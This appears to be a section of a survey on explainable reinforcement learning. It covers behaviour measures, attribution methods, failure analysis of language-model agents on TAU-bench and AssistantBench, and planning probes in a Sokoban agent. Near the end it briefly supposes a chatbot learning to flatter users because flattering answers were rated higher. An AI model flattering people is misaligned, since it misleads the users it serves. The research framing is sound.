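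### Expressing a behaviour as a number

Rachum and colleagues object that XRL researchers often write about "behaviour" without defining it, and that some use the word for the whole policy. In *BXRL*, they propose that a behaviour has four properties:

- **Action-based:** it consists of actions the agent tends to choose.
- **Recurring:** it appears in more than one episode.
- **Graded:** a policy can show it strongly, weakly or to any degree in between.
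- **Scoped:** it concerns only certain situations or certain kinds of action.

They base these on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's account of dispositions, in which being a smoker means being likely to smoke in certain conditions. The robot's habit of charging first has all four properties.

They then define a behaviour measure as any function from a policy to a number:

$$m : \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

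Here $\Pi$ is the set of possible policies, and a higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. A measure of the robot's habit could be

$$m_{\text{charge}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{low}}}\left[\pi(\text{charge} \mid o)\right]$$

which is the average probability of charging over a fixed set of low-battery situations, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{low}}$. The robot always charges in them, so it scores 1. Because the set is fixed, engineers can calculate the score without running the robot. They can also calculate how a small change to any weight in its neural network would raise or lower the score. "Why does the robot always charge first?" becomes "Why is $m_{\text{charge}}$ high?"

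Their most persuasive example is a music recommender that can choose from millions of songs. It works well, except that it plays *The Final Countdown* by Europe for 10% of queries, and only this frequency needs explaining. Explaining one of those choices would not help, because there is nothing wrong with playing the song once. Explaining the whole policy would mostly describe choices that nobody is complaining about.

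However, an average of 10% could come from two different faults. The recommender might have a 10% chance of playing the song whatever the query, or it might always play the song for a particular tenth of queries. Rachum and colleagues seem to have the first fault in mind. In the second case, an ordinary explanation of one decision could work well, since it might identify the words in the query that trigger the song.

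The formal definition is also much broader than the four properties. It includes the expected return, which is a function of the policy once the environment is fixed. It also includes the difference between the probabilities of charging and delivering in a single situation, which Rachum and colleagues give as a way to ask why an agent prefers one action to another. So one decision is a special case of a behaviour. This makes the framework flexible, but it leaves open which unit researchers should explain.

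### Three methods that could explain a behaviour

Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could explain a behaviour measure. They have not implemented any of the adaptations.

One would adapt a method by Hu and colleagues that traces an action, or the agent's return, to training experiences. The influence of a training record $z_i$ on the behaviour would be

$$I_i = \left\langle \nabla_\theta\, m(\pi_\theta),\; \nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}(\theta, z_i) \right\rangle$$

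where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training objective. The formula compares the change in weights that would strengthen the behaviour with the change that the record called for. A positive score means that the record strengthened the behaviour. This suits the question about the new batteries, because the answer lies in training runs that used old ones. But each score covers only one round of training. If early breakdowns stopped the robot from trying immediate delivery in later rounds, the method would miss that effect.

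Another adaptation would use Shapley values to divide the behaviour measure, instead of the return, among the features the agent observes, but it would fail on the recommender. When the method hides a feature, it averages the recommender's choices over the queries that look the same without that feature. This changes which queries get the song, but the song's overall rate stays at 10% whichever features the method hides, so every feature gets a Shapley value of zero.

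Restricting the measure to certain situations avoids this. If the song plays for 40% of party queries, the features that identify a party query would share the credit for the extra 30 percentage points. The adaptation could therefore explain why a behaviour is more common in some situations than in others, but not why its overall rate is high.

The last adaptation uses COUNTERPOL, a method by Deshmukh and colleagues that looks for the smallest change to a policy that would give it a chosen return. With a behaviour measure, it would look for

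$$\pi_{\text{cf}} = \arg\min_{\pi}\Big[\,|m(\pi) - m^*| + k\,D_{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $m^*$ is the desired level of the behaviour, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the action probabilities have moved. The constant $k$ sets how heavily the search penalises that movement. The search produces a new policy, which someone has to compare with the original to see where they differ. Several equally small changes might work, and none of them would necessarily show what caused the behaviour.

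### Choosing the situations

Rachum and colleagues also built HighJax, a version of an existing driving simulator in which measures of behaviour are easier to define and calculate. In one training run, the agent first learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping to the right-hand lane. Later it sped up and crashed more often, because it gained more reward from the extra speed than it lost from the crashes.

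To measure this tendency, they picked six situations in which the agent had chosen an action that led to a crash two steps later, and averaged the probabilities of those actions. They tracked this average through training but left explaining it to future methods. The average could also mislead, since an agent might stop crashing in those six situations and still crash elsewhere.

They acknowledge that choosing situations can be very difficult. If one car changes lanes 20 metres behind a slower vehicle and another waits until it is 10 metres behind, both are overtaking, but a measure based on the 20-metre position could miss the second car's manoeuvre. Overtaking also takes several actions at different times. A policy's outputs may be nonsensical in situations it never reaches, which matters when comparing hundreds of policies on the same set of situations. They suggest possible solutions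 from other areas of machine learning, but these would make the measures much more complicated than an average probability.

### From segments of a run to whole runs

The segments that Rajapakse and colleagues studied are a practical alternative, because the method finds recurring patterns without needing them defined first. In one experiment with a simulated running robot, speed and saving energy had equal weight. Leaving out the segments in which the robot took small, slow hops raised the return for speed by 34% and lowered the return for saving energy by 15%. This suggests that the hops were one way the robot saved energy, although the paper's discussion accidentally reverses the two effects.

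The comparison used policies trained to imitate the robot's original policy. Even the one trained on every segment earned about 10% less reward for speed than the original, so imitation may account for part of the measured effect.

Much recent work on trajectories concerns agents built on language models, which carry out tasks by writing text and using tools such as search engines and booking systems. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula and colleagues argue that feature attribution suits single predictions but cannot reliably show where such an agent went wrong. They recommend combining an explanation with a log of the agent's actions and checks on the explanation's reliability.

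They used two benchmarks. In TAU-bench Airline, an agent handles 50 customer-service requests, such as changing a flight, by talking to a simulated customer and using booking tools. In AssistantBench, an agent searches the web to answer questions that would take a person several minutes, of which they used 33. The airline agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and the web agent on GPT-4.1, both released in April 2025. GPT-5 then labelled each log with which of six kinds of error it contained, and was not given information on whether the agent had succeeded.

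These are the results for the airline agent:

| Kind of error | Failed runs with it | Successful runs with it | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the current state | 52.6% | 19.4% | 37.5% | 73.5% |
| Actions that don't fit the goal | 63.2% | 41.9% | 52.0% | 72.0% |
| Departing from the plan | 21.1% | 12.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Failing to notice or recover from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
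| Choosing the wrong tool | 26.3% | 29.0% | 64.3% | 61.1% |
| Using a tool incorrectly | 31.6% | 45.2% | 70.0% | 56.7% |

State-tracking errors were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. An agent makes such an error if, for example, it keeps using a travel date after the customer has changed it. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs, perhaps because agents could usually recover from it.

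### How far the airline results carry

The percentages do not match the 28 successes and 22 failures that Chaduvula and colleagues report. They correspond to 16 runs with a state-tracking error, 6 of which succeeded, and 34 runs without one, 25 of which succeeded. That makes 31 successes and 19 failures, and the other five rows give the same totals. The paper's 56% success rate and $11.36 cost match an entry on the *TAU-bench Airline* page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project that compares AI agents.

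At least three runs must therefore have different outcomes in the two sets of figures. If three runs without a state-tracking error really failed, the success rates would be 37.5% with an error and 64.7% without. If the three failed runs had an error, the rates would be 18.8% and 73.5%. Either way, runs with a state-tracking error would succeed less often, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

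The sample is also small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the reported difference. The study compared six kinds of error, and after correcting for that, the difference would not be statistically significant.

Even the labels "success" and "failure" are doubtful. According to the leaderboard's page for *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or instructions. A corrected version, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, omits these tasks. Some of the faulty answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy prohibited it from cancelling, so an agent that followed the policy could be marked as failing.

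Chaduvula and colleagues report 2 successes in 33 AssistantBench tasks (6%), alongside an accuracy of 17.39%. The figures probably differ because of how they are scored, not because of an arithmetical mistake. Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) designed *AssistantBench*'s accuracy score to give partial credit and reported exact matches separately. For example, an answer of 200 when the correct number is 100 earns about 0.7. The leaderboard's *AssistantBench* page gives the same 17.39% for GPT-4.1.

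Two successful runs are too few to identify what makes an agent succeed. The web agent chose the wrong tool in 15 of its 31 failed runs and in neither successful run, and Chaduvula and colleagues call this error a "hard blocker". But if the 15 errors had been distributed at random across the 33 runs, there would still have been a 29% chance that neither successful run contained one.

A more basic problem with the comparison to feature attribution is that the study never applied attribution to the agents. Its example of a single-prediction system was a classifier that decides whether a job advert is for an IT job. The study tested whether the classifier's explanations stayed stable when the advert changed slightly, and a simple version of the classifier did well, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The study did not run that test on the agents' explanations.

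For the airline agent, they trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict success from the six kinds of error, then used SHAP to explain its predictions. SHAP ranked actions that didn't fit the goal as most influential, followed by state-tracking errors. But the regression received only six yes-or-no values for each run, so no explanation of it could show at which step the run went wrong. The experiment does not show that attribution would fail if applied to the agent's own decisions.

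*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) applies attribution to agents' own trajectories. It looks for the parts of a run, and then the individual sentences, that led an agent to act as it did. In some cases the decisive influence was something the agent had retrieved from its memory. The researchers built only eight test cases, so this is weak evidence about how well attribution works, but it shows that attribution can be applied to trajectories. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) similarly ranks the messages, tool results and other parts of a run that contributed to a behaviour.

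### Finding the decisive step

Identifying a kind of error is easier than finding the step that caused a failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that ordinary programs often stop with an error message where they fail, while an agent built on a language model can carry on and eventually produce a wrong or unsafe result. It also reports that even leading models did very badly at finding the responsible step in the Who&When benchmark.

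*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that, in a similar test, language models that only read the log found the right step 2% to 4% of the time. AgentScope, a more structured method, gathers evidence from the whole run and tries to separate root causes from their later effects. It found the right step 28% to 31% of the time, a large improvement, but still missed it in most cases.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the right step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) defines it as the decisive step that introduced the failure, but notes that human labels of such steps are costly and often ambiguous. In the robot's case, someone might blame this morning's long route, which drained the battery, or the decision to charge at noon. An engineer with a simulator could change one decision at a time and rerun the day, but might find that changing either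 one would have made the parcel arrive on time.

### A plan inside a single moment

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent's internal state at one moment can contain a plan for much of the run. This challenges the assumption, shared by all the work above, that explaining several steps requires looking at several steps. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Planning ahead helps because a bad push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. The agent learned by trial and error and had no explicit model of the game.

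The researchers guessed that the agent might keep track of two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which it would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". They then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict these facts from the agent's internal state. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, which suggests that most of the information was already in the agent's internal state and was not computed by the probes.

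Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although some plans had a gap or other flaw. The agent seemed to build these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes replaced a route that would not work. When Bush and colleagues made it wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

A probe can find information that an agent never uses, so they also changed the plans. They built puzzles with a short and a long route, then altered the agent's internal state to favour the long one. Depending on which of the network's three layers they altered, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Similar changes based on untrained probes worked in 28% to 34% of attempts for walking and 4% to 32% for boxes. This is much stronger evidence than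 a saliency map, because it shows that changing the plan changes what the agent does.

If the delivery robot had a plan like this, the company could compare its planned actions with its actual ones, which is one of the things Langley and colleagues wanted from an explainable agent. An explanation of one decision could then include the steps planned after it.

Trajectories are still needed despite this result. Sokoban is fully visible and has no chance events, so the agent can work out the consequences of its moves from the board. A plan made before a delivery could not show that a lift broke halfway through. Bush and colleagues also had to guess in advance what the agent might represent, which would be harder for a hospital robot or a language model. They found signs of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent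 can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Their method came from general XAI research on neural networks, where people use probes to find concepts in image and language models. But this task is sequential, so the researchers looked for concepts about the agent's future actions, which they could label only after watching the rest of the game.

### Whether language-model agents belong to explainable reinforcement learning

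Language models make the boundary of XRL harder to draw because reinforcement learning is usually only part of their training. They first learn to predict text, and developers then train them further, often with reinforcement learning based on people's ratings or on success at tasks. Bush and colleagues compare their agent's revised plans with the self-correction of DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose reasoning abilities came mainly from reinforcement learning.

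XRL could cover every system trained with some reinforcement learning, or only those trained mainly with it, but neither boundary is very useful to someone trying to find out why an agent booked the wrong flight. The broader one includes a chatbot that answers one question and stops, even though nothing it does affects a later step. The narrower one excludes many agents that book flights and write software.

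Researchers are not strict about what counts as XRL for simpler agents either. Rajapakse and colleagues call their work XRL, but the agent they explain is a Decision Transformer, a network that learned to predict actions from stored trajectories rather than by trial and error. Their method would make just as much sense for a robot that learned by copying a human operator.

For questions about one run, the training method often matters little, as with the three delivery robots that all charged first. If an airline agent uses the old date after a customer has changed it, a reader can find the mistake in the log however the agent was trained. This is a reason to classify such explanations under the wider field of sequential decision-making. Yet research on language-model agents has developed partly separately from XRL. For example, *From Features to Actions* cites a study of SHAP in reinforcement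 learning but none of the main XRL surveys.

Some XRL methods would also be hard to transfer to language models. Reward decomposition and HIGHLIGHTS need action values, which a language model does not normally provide. What counts as one action is also unclear, because developers may treat each word or part of a word as an action during training, while the customer cares about the whole booking.

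Behaviour measures transfer more easily beyond reinforcement learning. Rachum and colleagues suggest using them for ordinary classifiers and for language models, for example to measure how readily a chatbot gives in when a user objects. A bank could measure how often its loan classifier rejects people from one district, which is a recurring pattern even though each application is a separate case. Recurring behaviour is therefore not a good reason to separate XRL from the rest of XAI.

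The training method matters more when someone asks where a recurring behaviour came from. A chatbot might flatter its users because people rated flattering answers higher during reinforcement learning, or because it had already learned to flatter from the text it was trained to predict. The adaptation of Hu and colleagues' method could search only the reinforcement learning records for the cause. To rule out the earlier text, researchers would also need XAI methods developed for models trained on fixed data.
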